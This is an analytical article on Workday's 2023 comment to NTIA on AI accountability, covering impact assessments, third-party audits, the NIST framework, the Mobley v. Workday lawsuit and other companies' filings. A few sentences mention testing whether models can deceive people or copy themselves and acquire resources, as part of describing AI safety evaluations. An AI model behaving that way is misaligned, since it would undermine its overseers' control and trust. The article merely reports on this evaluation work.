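# Workday's 2023 comment to NTIA on AI accountability policy

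## NTIA's inquiry and Workday's stake in it, spring 2023

Workday, a software company in Pleasanton, California, makes products that employers use to manage their staff and finances and to collect and sort job applications. In June 2023 it sent a written comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency that had asked the public how the makers and users of AI systems should answer for the harm those systems do. Workday supported regulation aimed at AI that plays a part in decisions such as hiring. Companies would comply mainly by writing impact assessments, which review the harm a system could do and the steps taken to reduce it. They would use the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as a common guide.

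NTIA received more than 1,400 comments but could not issue rules based on them. Workday's comment is of interest mainly because the company makes the kind of tool that such rules would cover, and a rejected applicant had sued it over its screening tools four months earlier.

### What NTIA asked, and who answered

NTIA advises the President on telecommunications and information policy. It can collect views, publish reports and recommend laws, but binding rules on hiring software must come from Congress, states, cities or regulators with their own powers. So it began with a request for comment (RFC), a list of questions that anyone may answer in writing. It published the RFC in the Federal Register (2023), the federal government's official journal, on April 13 and accepted answers until June 12. NTIA published its promised report based on those answers in March 2024.

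The RFC had 34 questions under six headings. NTIA asked what audits and assessments are for, which existing models are worth copying, who in the supply chain should be accountable, what records companies should keep, what hinders accountability, and what government should do. It adopted NIST's broad definition of an AI system, which covers systems that produce predictions and recommendations as well as decisions. That breadth matters for Workday, which maintains that its customers, not its software, decide whom to hire.

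Several questions directly concerned Workday's business. NTIA pointed out that a developer (the organization that designs and builds a tool) may train it on a customer's data without knowing how the customer collected the data. A deployer (the organization that uses the tool on people) may use it in ways the developer never intended. NTIA asked how vendors should work with customers on an audit. Question 22 used automated hiring tools as its example. A vendor may hold performance data from other employers that the employer under audit lacks, or it may have limited its own access to data to protect privacy. NTIA also asked what audits cost and who should pay, whether rules should go sector by sector or apply across the economy, and whether they need to be uniform nationwide.

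Four days after the deadline, NTIA (2023) reported roughly 1,447 comments. According to NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), about 1,250 came from individuals writing for themselves and about 175 from organizations or people writing in an institutional role. Of those 175, about 48% (some 84 comments) came from industry, including trade associations, about 37% from nonprofit advocacy groups, and about 15% from universities and other research bodies.

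### Assessment or audit

Much of the inquiry concerned whether the organization that built or uses an AI system should check it, or whether someone else should. The question applies to Workday's Candidate Skills Match. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the tool extracts skills from a job posting and an application and works out how closely they match. The employer then sees a rating of "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", or a note that the score is pending or that the tool could not produce one. Employers can switch the tool on or off.

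NTIA conceded in the Federal Register that people use the words "assessment" and "audit" without standard definitions. An assessment is often an organization's internal review of a system to find risks. An audit is often an outsider's review, at one point in time, against accepted benchmarks. (Internal audits and external assessments exist too, so the label alone settles little.)

NTIA did not prescribe what an impact assessment should contain, but it listed the usual subjects: bias, whether the tool works, privacy, and whether people can understand the output. As the developer of Candidate Skills Match, Workday could record what the rating should tell a recruiter, what data its engineers trained the tool on, and whether ratings in testing differed by race, sex or age. It could also record how often the tool missed a skill because an applicant had described it in unusual words, and what the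 engineers did about that. An employer could record, for example, which vacancies it uses the rating for, whether recruiters ever open the applications of people who score "low", and what happens when an applicant complains or asks for an accommodation.

Neither document would cover the whole. Laufer (2024), a senior policy manager at Workday, made the same division on the company's behalf in *Workday's Perspective on AI Regulation at the State-Level*. According to Laufer, developers control a tool's design and training but cannot see a customer's data or settings, while deployers control its use and make the decisions that affect people.

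In a third-party audit, someone who neither built nor bought the tool would check it against a standard. One such standard in hiring is the four-fifths rule, a rough screen for discrimination used in the US. Under this rule, a selection procedure should pass each group at a rate at least 80% of the rate for the group that does best. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and that the tool rates 500 of the men and 350 of the women "good" or better. The rates are 50% and 35%, and the ratio is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70, so the tool falls short. Workday or the employer could do the same calculation in an impact assessment, but an outside auditor adds some assurance that nobody chose the sample or the definition of passing to get a favorable result.

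An audit needs data, though, and hiring data can be hard to get. Workday hosts its customers' applicant records, but it told the US District Court for the Northern District of California that its contracts bar it from accessing them and that it had no way to determine applicants' ages. The judge was not persuaded that this made it impossible to find the people affected. The contracts make an exception for court orders, which an ordinary auditor doesn't have, and ages can often be estimated from graduation years. NTIA distinguished "white box" audits, in which the company cooperates and opens up its models, from "black box" audits, in which outsiders test the system without the company's help. Only a white box audit would reach most of the data Workday holds.

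NTIA noted the concern that a narrow audit could give false assurance. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) cites Stanford research that found a hiring tool can pass a bias audit in aggregate while systematically screening out Black applicants.

An organization that writes an impact assessment normally keeps it private unless a law or contract requires disclosure. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2022 bill in Congress, would have required companies to produce assessments for the Federal Trade Commission. Audits may go to the public or only to a regulator; a District of Columbia bill would have sent them to the District's attorney general. Unless a law requires publication, an applicant with a "low" rating may see neither the assessment nor the audit.

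NTIA often compared AI audits with financial audits, which let outsiders trust a company's accounts. The comparison held only in part in 2023. Accountants work to fairly uniform rules, whereas NTIA itself listed inadequate standards, poor access to systems and a shortage of qualified people among the barriers to auditing AI. A company that prefers impact assessments can cite those barriers and add that its own engineers know the system best and can review it throughout development. The obvious objection is that a company reviewing its own product has reasons to be lenient, which would remain true even if better audit standards weakened the company's case.

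### The NIST framework

Both kinds of review need some agreement on what to look for, and the nearest thing to one in the United States was the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, issued in January 2023. It divides the work into four functions: "govern" (setting policies and assigning responsibility), "map" (working out what a system is for and whom it could affect), "measure" (testing and tracking the risks) and "manage" (deciding which risks to act on and acting on them). The framework is voluntary, so an employer using Candidate Skills Match could carry out all four and still be free to ignore what it found. A US-EU roadmap that NTIA quotes describes the framework as "not a compliance mechanism" and warns against using it as a checklist on its own. It also sets no passing threshold like the four-fifths rule. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House recommended that NIST remove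 references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework, but did not propose making it binding.

### What Workday had at stake

Workday sells subscriptions to software for finance, human resources and planning. In August 2024 Laufer reported that Workday had over 10,000 customers worldwide, more than 7,000 of them in the United States, and that its platform processed nearly one in four US job applications. An application can pass through the platform without any AI rating it. To show how unwieldy a group lawsuit would be, Workday told the court that employers had used its platform to reject 1.1 billion applications since September 2020. That figure is not a count of rejections by AI, and the judge called it a rough estimate that ignored the limits on who could join the lawsuit.

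Rules on hiring tools can affect Workday directly, through duties on developers, or indirectly, through duties on the customers who deploy its products. Those customers will then want documents, test results and perhaps data from Workday before they renew. New York City had already passed a law requiring bias audits of certain automated hiring tools, and New Jersey had a similar bill. One product sold to thousands of employers could face a different test in each place, which gives a vendor a commercial reason to want a single standard and a say in what it contains. Workday had sent comments to NIST and to New York City before it wrote to NTIA.

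### Mobley v. Workday

Workday was also facing a lawsuit, which Derek Mobley filed in February 2023 (Bloomberg Law, *Judge Denies Workday’s Bid to Narrow AI-Powered Age Bias Claims*, 2025). Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' Workday pages from 2017 on, met the requirements, and got none of them. He says he submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) summarizes his claims that Workday's tools learned from biased data and reflect employers' biases, and that the platform's personality tests screen out people with conditions like his.

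The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it, according to the employment-law blog Law and the Workplace (2024). That July, Judge Rita Lin allowed part of the amended complaint to proceed. She held that Mobley had not shown Workday to be an "employment agency", but that it could be liable as an "agent" of employers if, as he alleged, they had given it the job of rejecting or advancing candidates. Workday had argued that legislators should fix any gap in the law. Lin answered that Congress had already done so by including "agent" in the statutes. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, according to the law firm Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024). Mobley could still pursue his claim of disparate impact, which means that a practice falls harder on a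 protected group, regardless of intent.

In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed as a collective action, open to people aged 40 and over whom Workday's AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened but not recommended. Substantial allegations can be enough at that stage, without proof. In March 2026, HR Dive reported, she held that the federal age-discrimination law covers job applicants as well as employees. In June she ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law and a claim that its software treats signs such as employment gaps as stand-ins for disability. None of these rulings decides whether the tools discriminate.

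Workday denies that they do. In a statement quoted by Sellers, it said that its technology looks only at job qualifications and that it tests its products rigorously to make sure they do not harm protected groups. On November 10, 2026, it asked Lin to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes and to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to the summary of the two filings in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself a vendor that made none of the decisions at issue, and argues that for the overwhelming majority of those who joined, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. That last point is weaker than it looks,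 because most applicants anywhere get rejection or silence, and a disparate impact claim depends on differences in rates between groups. The plaintiffs' evidence also has a gap, because by Workday's account their expert did not analyze age, which was missing from the data handed over in the case. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

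## What Workday asked for in June 2023

Workday explained what it wanted in two documents: its comment to NTIA and a four-page policy paper from the same month, *Towards Trusted Innovation* (2023). NTIA's account of the inquiry, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), cites the comment in at least four notes, all to its first two pages.

The one passage Goodman quotes from the comment appears almost word for word in the paper, so the comment and the paper probably share much of their argument. But the paper also contains requests that don't appear in any of those four notes, and Workday may not have made all of them to NTIA.

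| Request | In the comment, as Goodman cites it | In the June 2023 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Match the rules to the risk | Yes (page 1) | Yes |
| Focus on consequential decisions | Yes (page 2) | Yes, in nearly the same words |
| Treat a tool differently if a person makes the decision | No citation | Yes |
| Have companies assess their own systems | Yes (page 1) | Yes, through impact assessments |
| Use the NIST framework | Yes, as a basis for self-assessment (page 1) | Yes, in federal agencies and among vendors selling them high-risk tools |
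| Hold off on requiring third-party audits | Only the point that external standards are immature (page 1) | Yes |
| Give developers and deployers separate duties | No citation | Yes |

The paper ends by asking for skills-based hiring in government and more detailed federal labor market data, two requests that have less to do with accountability. Workday argued that AI is essential to large-scale skills-based hiring, which is also a reason to buy a product like Candidate Skills Match.

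### Consequential decisions

A consequential decision is one about a person's access to an essential opportunity. The passage that Goodman quotes gives hiring, promotion and dismissal as examples, and the paper also lists access to credit, health care and housing. Workday argued that rules should apply where AI carries the highest risk of harm to individuals, and said the European Union, Canada, the United Kingdom and Singapore were already moving toward this approach. It also cited the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a bill in Congress that singled out AI tools posing a "consequential risk".

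Workday sells hiring software, and this request named hiring, so the rules would cover its own business. Workday could instead have asked lawmakers to concentrate on chatbots, which were getting most of the attention in 2023.

A focus on decisions leaves some things out. Commenters also told NTIA they worried about AI that monitors workers and its effects on their health. Software that tracks a warehouse worker's pace doesn't affect that person's access to a job until a manager uses the figures to promote or dismiss someone. Under Workday's approach, the rules might apply only at that point, even though the worker has been monitored all along.

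### The controlling-factor test

Workday also wanted lawmakers to distinguish between tools that replace human decisions and tools that inform them. It argued that an automated tool can make decisions faster and in greater numbers than a person can, and without a person's judgment. It said that an informed person who uses a tool's output stays in control of the final decision and accountable for it.

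Workday offered two regulatory models, California's bill AB 331 and New York City's Local Law 144. It called AB 331 "a promising benchmark for AI regulation" because the bill targeted tools that are "the controlling factor" in a consequential decision. By Workday's account, Local Law 144 focuses on tools that overrule or outweigh human decision-making.

It is not obvious how the test would apply to a common kind of hiring tool. Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for one job, and a tool ranks them by how well the applicants' skills match the posting. A recruiter reads the top 40, interviews eight people and hires one, leaving the other 360 applications unopened.

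The ranking fairly clearly only informed the decision about the eight people who got interviews, since the recruiter read their applications, met them and chose among them. That is harder to say of the applicant in 350th place, whose application went unread only because of its rank. One could say that a human made the decision, because the recruiter chose to stop at 40, or that the ranking settled the outcome for 90% of the applicants. The answer depends on whether "the decision" means filling the job or rejecting a particular person, and Workday did not specify which it meant.

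Small differences in wording could change the result. AB 331 referred to "a controlling factor", while Workday wrote "the controlling factor". Under the bill, the ranking and the recruiter could perhaps both be controlling factors. New York City's final rules cover an employer that relies only on a score or ranking, which seems to describe what happened to the 360. They also cover an employer that gives the score more weight than any other single criterion, even if a person makes the final choice.

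Coverage could also depend on how the employer uses the software, which the vendor never sees. The same software is probably not covered if the recruiter reads all 400 applications and uses the ranking only to decide what to read first, but it is covered if the employer sets it to reject everyone below 100th place automatically.

The objection to the test is that it favors vendors like Workday. Workday maintains that its customers decide whom to hire, so a law limited to tools that control the hiring decision might not cover many of its screening products. Workday's reasons for being strict with automated tools (speed, volume and the absence of human judgment) apply equally to the 360 applicants whom nobody considered.

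Still, there are reasons for a law not to cover everything that informs a hiring decision. A recruiter who reads an application can notice a skill that the tool missed. A law that broad would also cover a lot of fairly harmless software, such as a tool that suggests interview questions. Tools outside the new rules would not be exempt from existing law. Workday acknowledged that anti-discrimination laws may already apply to AI, and Derek Mobley is suing the company under such laws.

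Workday used the phrase "informed human", which ought to mean more than having a recruiter somewhere in the process, but it proposed no way to check that the human is informed. A test of how many rejected applicants a person considered would fit Workday's argument better than a test of who made the final decision.

### Impact assessments

Workday recommended impact assessments for the tools that the rules did cover. Many companies already know how to write them, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and several US state privacy laws require them. Developers and deployers can both carry out an assessment and repeat it as the tool changes. They can also start without waiting for technical standards, which was probably the most important practical advantage over audits in 2023.

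Workday called the assessments "proven", but the evidence it gave was that companies are familiar with them, which doesn't show that they prevent harm. It also described a growing consensus among lawmakers, business leaders and civil society that assessments were the most promising accountability tool for high-risk AI. But Goodman records that the AFL-CIO, the main federation of US labor unions, told NTIA that self-regulation and self-certification do not protect workers well enough, and that it wanted mandatory audits. The engineering association IEEE saw "a clear conflict of interest" in letting developers certify their own software.

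IEEE's objection only partly applies to impact assessments, which are not certificates. A company that finds and records a problem has done something useful even if no outsider checks its work. The greater danger is that the company chooses a measure that does not reveal the problem.

Suppose again that a developer is assessing the ranking tool, this time with 200 men and 200 women as applicants, and finds that the average ranks of the two groups are identical. The recruiter reads only the top 40 applications, which come from 30 men and 10 women, or 15% of the men and 5% of the women. The ratio of these rates is 0.05 / 0.15 = 0.33, far below the 0.80 of the four-fifths rule. Both calculations are correct, and a company doing its own assessment could report only the average.

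Global Partners Digital, a human rights organization, raised a similar concern with NTIA, warning that without measurable standards, impact assessments could give an appearance of accountability without achieving much of it. This is awkward for Workday, which favored assessments partly because they don't depend on unfinished standards. Companies can start sooner without standards, but outsiders then have less basis for judging the assessments. Workday did ask the government to invest in technical standards and speed up their development, which would help with both assessments and audits. The paper did not address who should see the results of an assessment.

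### Whether assessments would be mandatory

Workday asked policymakers to "leverage" impact assessments, which could mean anything from encouraging them to writing them into law. It may well have supported mandatory assessments, but the word "mandatory" does not appear in the paper.

There are good reasons to read it as a request for a legal duty. Workday presented the whole paper as recommendations for AI regulation, and the privacy assessments it cited as a precedent are legal requirements. AB 331, the bill it praised, did not pass, but it would have required developers and deployers of covered tools to write an impact assessment every year and give it to California's Civil Rights Department. Deployers would also have had to notify people when using such a tool to make a consequential decision about them.

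Workday praised AB 331 for its controlling-factor test and did not mention the bill's assessment requirement. Workday did use the word "require" when it discussed vendors that sell to the federal government.

The evidence from the comment is more limited. Goodman cites it for the view that developers and deployers should assess their own systems, and again for the view that internal evaluation is more mature than external evaluation. She cites BSA, a software trade association, rather than Workday for the proposal that government should require impact assessments of high-risk systems. But she gives BSA only as an example, so Workday's omission does not prove much.

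The passage that the two documents share also differs slightly. Workday wrote that "AI frameworks" should focus on consequential decisions in the comment, and "AI regulatory frameworks" in the paper. NTIA had asked about both self-regulation and regulation, and the comment's wording could cover either.

On balance, the paper makes most sense if the law would require assessments, but in the known passages Workday does not go as far as asking NTIA for mandatory assessments.

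### Third-party audits

In the paper, Workday called AI auditing promising in the medium and long term but opposed "premature" requirements for third-party audits. Auditors had no agreed technical standards or common criteria for testing AI tools, and no binding professional standards governed their work. Workday argued that legally required audits would therefore produce inconsistent results and could reduce trust in AI. Goodman does not list Workday among her examples of commenters who opposed audit requirements. She cites it only on the immaturity of external standards, so the explicit request for delay comes from the paper.

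Workday cited the White House's 2023 plan for AI research and development, which described the difficulty of scaling up audits without standards, and a letter from 23 attorneys general, who wanted audits to follow common criteria. Goodman quotes a comment from 23 attorneys general, apparently the same letter, in which they also favored requiring companies to disclose key elements of high-risk systems so that individuals could judge whether the systems are fair. Workday's paper did not request such a requirement.

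The International Organization for Standardization usually takes about three years to develop a standard from proposal to publication, so waiting for one proposed in June 2023 could have meant waiting until mid-2026. Workday did not specify a date or a minimum set of standards that would be enough to end the delay.

Some of the missing criteria are not really technical. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told NTIA that a standard for bias audits may have to set how much a system's performance can vary by race or gender before it counts as biased. Engineers can measure the variation, but they have no special authority to decide how much is acceptable. US hiring already has a rough answer in the four-fifths rule, so the case for delay is weaker in Workday's own market than in many others. An auditor would still need standards for things like data quality and whether the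 tool works.

Workday submitted its *Public Comments on Proposed Rule Amendments* (2023) to New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection in January, while the department was working on the rules for Local Law 144. In its June comment to NTIA, Workday cited the law as a good example of how to limit the scope of regulation, but did not mention the bias audits that the law requires.

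### The NIST framework

Workday asked federal agencies to adopt the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and to require it of vendors that sell them high-risk AI tools. This is the most explicit legal duty in the paper, and it would apply to Workday whenever it sold such a tool to an agency. It would do less for people applying to private employers, although a vendor that changes its product for the government may well sell the same version to everyone else.

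Workday noted that the federal National AI Advisory Committee had made similar recommendations. The committee's wording, which Goodman quotes, was a little looser because it allowed contractors to adopt the NIST framework "or a similar framework". Even Workday's stricter version might not require much in practice, because the framework sets no threshold that a tool must pass.

Before the framework existed, Workday commented on an earlier NIST draft plan, asking the institute to consider a collaborative process to develop a framework for trustworthy AI and offering to take part. By June 2023, Workday described itself as an early advocate of the resulting framework and a participant in its development, and it was building the framework into its own risk management. A federal requirement would therefore cost Workday less than it would cost a competitor starting from nothing. This commercial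 advantage is hardly scandalous, since NIST developed the framework in an open process that included academics and civil society groups, and a company that already uses it is in a reasonable position to recommend it.

Workday also wanted the United States to promote the framework abroad, so that companies would not face different rules in each country. It prioritized compatibility with the EU's AI Act, under which high-risk systems need a conformity assessment, a check against the law's requirements before release.

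### Developers and deployers

Workday asked for separate duties for developers and deployers, based on what each can see and control. Laufer later applied this division to state laws. Workday compared the division to the way privacy laws assign duties by role, and cited a distinction by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) between AI "in the lab" and AI "in the field".

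With the ranking tool, the developer would be responsible for how the software scores skills, and the employer for the recruiter's decision to read only 40 applications. That division seems fair but incomplete, because the gap between men and women in the example comes from both choices together. The developer may not know where the recruiter stops reading, and the employer may not know why the tool puts so many men at the top, so each could write an accurate assessment of its own part and miss the gap.

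Goodman quotes Workday's comment when discussing this difficulty. She writes that an employer might need to know whether a hiring tool's training data match the employer's applicant pool well enough, and how the tool's design guards against bias. Only the developer is likely to have that information. Workday asked for duties based on each company's role, but it did not ask for a duty for companies to share information with each other.

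## How other companies and trade groups answered

BSA is a trade association for companies that sell software to other businesses, and its members in June 2023 included Workday, Salesforce, Microsoft and IBM. In its *Comments on the National Information and Telecommunications Administration AI Accountability Policy*, BSA proposed that developers give deployers the information they reasonably need to write an impact assessment, such as a tool's capabilities, known limitations and intended uses (page 9).

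Other business groups wanted fewer legal requirements than BSA did. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *NTIA AI Accountability* (2023), preferred existing laws and voluntary guidance. So did Business Roundtable (2023), an association of more than 200 chief executives, and HR Policy Association (2023), which represents the personnel chiefs of nearly 400 large employers, the kind of company that buys Workday's software. SIIA (2023), a software and information trade association with over 450 member companies, took a position between BSA's and that of the other groups.

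OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) and Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023) are mainly about the most capable general-purpose models, which both companies build.

The numbers in the table are page numbers, except those marked "Q", which refer to NTIA's questions. The page numbers for Business Roundtable and OpenAI come from Goodman.

| Filer | Impact assessments required by law? | Third-party audits required? | Role of the NIST framework | Systems to cover |
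|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSA | Yes, for developers and deployers (2, 13–14) | No, the field is immature (2) | A suitable guide, like BSA's own framework (7) | High-risk uses (14) |
| SIIA | Agencies would decide for high-risk systems (8) | Not across the board, but possible for high-risk systems (5, 7) | "Cornerstone" of US policy (6) | High-risk systems, defined by sector (8) |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | No request; privacy law before any AI law (Q25) | No (Q1) | Voluntary common framework (Q3, Q9) | The most harmful uses (Q7) |
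| Business Roundtable | No, encourage self-assessment (5) | No, voluntary efforts are enough (5) | Voluntary basis for further work | Depends on use and degree of risk |
| HR Policy Association | No duties beyond discrimination law (5) | Not "at this time" (7) | No request; NIST's work on standards is unfinished (7) | Depends on risk at work (4) |
| OpenAI | Perhaps risk assessments, as a license condition (6) | Undecided | Part of harmonizing expectations | Future, most capable models |
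| Anthropic | Required disclosure of model evaluations (1, 10) | Yes, outside testing before release (2–3, 10) | NIST could set evaluation standards (1–2) | Highly capable models (13) |

### Assessments as a legal duty

BSA wanted Congress to require impact assessments from both developers and deployers of high-risk systems. A company would write one before launch, repeat it every year, and update it after a material change in the system's purpose or the type of data it used (page 10). The developer would record the system's limitations, the data behind it and how it was evaluated before sale. The deployer would record what it used the system for, how it notified the people affected, and how it monitored the results (pages 10–11). The known passages of Workday's comment contain no proposal this specific.

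Workday helped write BSA's argument for assessments, though its membership in BSA doesn't prove that it agreed with every line of the group's comment. BSA supported its preference for assessments by quoting a "recent report on AI accountability", which called them familiar, practical without technical standards, and able to adapt as AI changes. The consultancy Access Partnership and Workday itself wrote that report, but BSA named them only in a footnote (page 3). BSA and Workday are therefore not really independent sources when they give the same reasons for assessments.

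A company that already assesses its products has a reason to want a law that makes its competitors do the same. BSA argued that without a federal law, responsible companies would continue to address risks while others would not, and states might impose conflicting duties (page 13). It wanted the federal law to override state laws (page 15). For a vendor selling one product nationwide, overriding state laws could be worth more than the assessments cost.

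Two of BSA's larger members, Microsoft and Salesforce, also filed their own comments. According to Search Engine Journal, Microsoft wanted to build on the NIST framework to speed up impact assessments and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Goodman reports that Salesforce wanted AI rules to be largely consistent across industries, with different treatment for some uses (page 9).

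The Chamber wanted Congress to pass a national privacy law before any AI legislation. Congress had debated a privacy law without passing one, so AI legislation would have had to wait until that debate ended. Business Roundtable asked policymakers to look for gaps in existing law before writing new rules. HR Policy Association wanted new guidelines to be "co-extensive with existing anti-discrimination laws" (page 5).

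When the association surveyed its members in June 2023, however, a majority reported that the lack of a federal AI law was an obstacle to accountability, as was the lack of a safe harbor for employers acting in good faith. Members also complained of vendors that lacked adequate data or were unwilling to share information that an independent review would need (page 3). The association named no vendors and gave no percentages, so the survey is weak evidence about Workday in particular. But one would expect such complaints from customers if developers and deployers each had duties and neither had to tell the other much.

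The customers' lobby and the vendors' lobby were closer on how to divide responsibility between developers and deployers than their positions on new laws suggest. The Chamber, which wanted few mandates, said developers "should be required" to give deployers instructions detailed enough to test for bias and train the system's users (question 15). It added that a developer should not be able to shift the whole burden to a deployer that uses the tool as instructed. There was less agreement on who should inform the public. Databricks, another BSA member, argued in a passage quoted by Goodman that any duty to tell people how a tool works should fall on the deployer.

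The Chamber also proposed that any new law on algorithmic bias include a defense for companies that had tested their systems and taken steps to fix them (question 16). If an employer found that its tool passed women at 70% of the rate for men and began working on the gap, the defense might protect it from a claim under the new law. That would give employers an incentive to test, but it would not help the women the tool had already screened out. The Chamber did not say how much progress an employer would have to make.

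SIIA wanted the agencies that know each sector to make these choices. It thought self-assessment and more transparency would be enough for most AI systems (page 5). For high-risk systems, agencies could choose from options including more thorough assessments, transparency reports and audits (pages 7–8). In hiring, the choice would presumably fall to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against workplace discrimination. SIIA named the EEOC as an agency already active on AI. SIIA saw possible value in a federal law to set up this arrangement and override state laws (page 10), but thought most of its proposals could go ahead without one (page 11).

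### Why they thought audits were premature

In its June paper, Workday raised doubts about audits that much of its industry shared. BSA told NTIA that auditors had few standards to audit against and no professional body to hold them to ethical rules (pages 2–3). HR Policy Association said that accepted standards for evaluating bias did not yet exist, so audits might give inconsistent results and deepen distrust (pages 7–8). The Chamber wanted more research, standardization and practitioners first.

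BSA made a sharper version of the argument, saying that where standards vary, a company can pick the auditor whose criteria suit it best, which makes the audit less meaningful (page 2). This is a good reason to distrust an audit that a company arranges for itself, but a weaker reason to prefer internal assessments, because a company assessing itself also chooses the criteria.

BSA and HR Policy Association also worried about giving outsiders trade secrets and applicants' personal data. BSA described how a company might protect both, with privacy protections designed for the auditor's access and similar safeguards for trade secrets (pages 5–6), but objected that this takes significant resources.

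The Chamber estimated that audits and assessments could cost up to hundreds of thousands of dollars and expected vendors to pass the cost on to deployers (question 28). The cost to each employer depends on what the auditor has to examine. A single $300,000 audit of a tool that 3,000 employers use would come to $100 per employer, but if each employer needed a $300,000 audit of its own settings and applicants, many would probably drop the tool. The Chamber's estimate also covers assessments, so it is an objection to BSA's proposal as well as to audits.

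Business Roundtable warned that some features of responsible AI may not lend themselves to technical standards at all, and HR Policy Association quoted NTIA's own remark that for some features consensus may be "difficult or impossible" (page 7). If they are right, a requirement that depends on complete standards might never take effect, even though the word "premature" suggests that the right time will come. Salesforce was more encouraging, at least in the passage that Goodman quotes. It said that standard definitions and methods would make audits more consistent, and that regulators would need them if they ever required outside certification (page 11).

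Anthropic agreed that the field was immature but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. It reported that one test of social bias in language models had taken eight researchers about six months to build (page 8), and that people skilled at red teaming worked almost exclusively inside private AI laboratories (page 3). It had also found it costly to support outside evaluations by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities. It wanted the government to first help create enough good testers, then make outside red teaming a condition of releasing advanced systems (pages 2–3).

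Anthropic's plan also involved a delay, but it ended in a requirement. Workday could have asked for the same in hiring, where setting a requirement is arguably easier because the four-fifths rule already existed. In 2023 there was no accepted threshold for whether a model could copy itself and acquire resources, one of the things the Alignment Research Center was testing for.

OpenAI thought independent assessments might become more valuable as models improved, but it saw no settled way to choose assessors or decide what they should measure a model against.

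### New York City's audit law

Workday differed most clearly from its allies on New York City's Local Law 144. Workday had praised the law's limited scope, but BSA told NTIA that other places should not copy the law (page 8). BSA objected to the outside audits and to calculations based on demographic categories that don't match the EEOC's. It also objected to making companies post each group's selection rates online, arguing that low rates might discourage people from applying.

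The HR Policy Association also disliked the law, partly because it prohibited "biased" algorithms without defining "biased" (page 7). These positions are just about compatible, since Workday praised the law for which tools it covers, while the others criticized what it requires companies to do. But someone who read only Workday's comment might not realize how unpopular the law was among Workday's peers.

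Workday also praised California's AB 331, which would have required giving assessments to regulators proactively, but BSA opposed that practice (page 6).

### Agreement on the NIST framework

Hardly anyone in business objected to the NIST framework. The Chamber called it the most appropriate one to use at scale across the United States (question 9). BSA had published a comparison showing how closely its own framework matched NIST's (page 7). SIIA also admired the NIST framework but noted that it does not define "high risk" (page 8), so a regulator could not use it alone to decide which systems to cover.

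Agreement came easily because the framework was voluntary. Workday wanted federal agencies to require vendors selling them high-risk tools to follow it, which the Chamber and Business Roundtable did not propose. Microsoft also supported a requirement, in a May 2023 policy paper that Goodman cites. Vendors of critical AI systems would have to attest to the government that they were following the framework, but outsiders would not necessarily check their claims.

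### Dangerous uses and dangerous models

Nearly all the commenters wanted stricter rules for riskier AI. Goodman lists twenty who did, including Workday, IEEE and academic researchers. They differed considerably in what they meant by risk.

Workday, BSA and SIIA all tied risk to how someone uses a system. SIIA borrowed a definition from Google that covers applications posing a material risk of significant harm to people or property, or of "imperiling access to essential services" (page 8). Like Workday, the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, a trade group for financial firms, singled out hiring. Goodman notes that it suggested focusing audits on high-risk uses such as hiring and lending.

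Anthropic measured risk by what a model can do, for example whether it can deceive people or launch cyberattacks (page 13). It suggested that, until better tests existed, developers should register with their government any training run of at least 10^26 operations (page 14). OpenAI supported registration and licensing for future models more capable than those already shown to be safe.

A rule that covers only highly capable models would almost certainly miss a tool like Candidate Skills Match, which does a narrow job but can still keep someone from getting an interview. A rule about consequential decisions would miss a very capable model that nobody uses to make them. The two approaches are compatible, and Microsoft in effect supported both, through its membership in BSA and its promise in July to support a licensing regime for highly capable models (Microsoft, 2023).

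In June 2026, Anthropic went further and proposed giving the government legal authority to block models that pose catastrophic risks, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments*.

Workday's most distinctive request was the controlling-factor test in its June paper. BSA, SIIA, the Chamber and HR Policy Association did not ask NTIA to treat a tool differently because a person makes the final decision. HR Policy Association said AI works best when it augments recruiters rather than replacing them (page 1), but it was describing good practice. It also quoted the EEOC's guidance that existing rules on hiring tests apply to algorithms that "make or inform" decisions (page 5). On that reading, federal discrimination law already covered more tools than the new rules Workday had in mind.

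### Whether companies can check themselves

Groups outside industry mostly wanted binding duties. The AFL-CIO wanted mandatory audits and a say for workers in impact assessments of systems that the government buys. The research institute Data & Society wanted a mandatory accountability framework and public datasheets describing the data behind each system. In *NTIA Request for Comment* (2023), the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) called for mandatory assessments, audits and certifications, backed by remedies that people could enforce. In August 2023, after the docket had closed, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two allied groups wrote that "self-regulation will fail to forestall AI harms". They complained, in a passage Goodman quotes, that rules relying mainly on companies' own audits, or on auditors they hire, strengthen the largest firms and make it harder for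 regulators to enforce the law.

EPIC's objection therefore also poses a problem for some supporters of audits. The Center for Democracy & Technology told NTIA that companies may avoid rigorous auditors and hire superficial ones instead. Requiring an outside auditor doesn't solve this if the company still chooses and pays the auditor.

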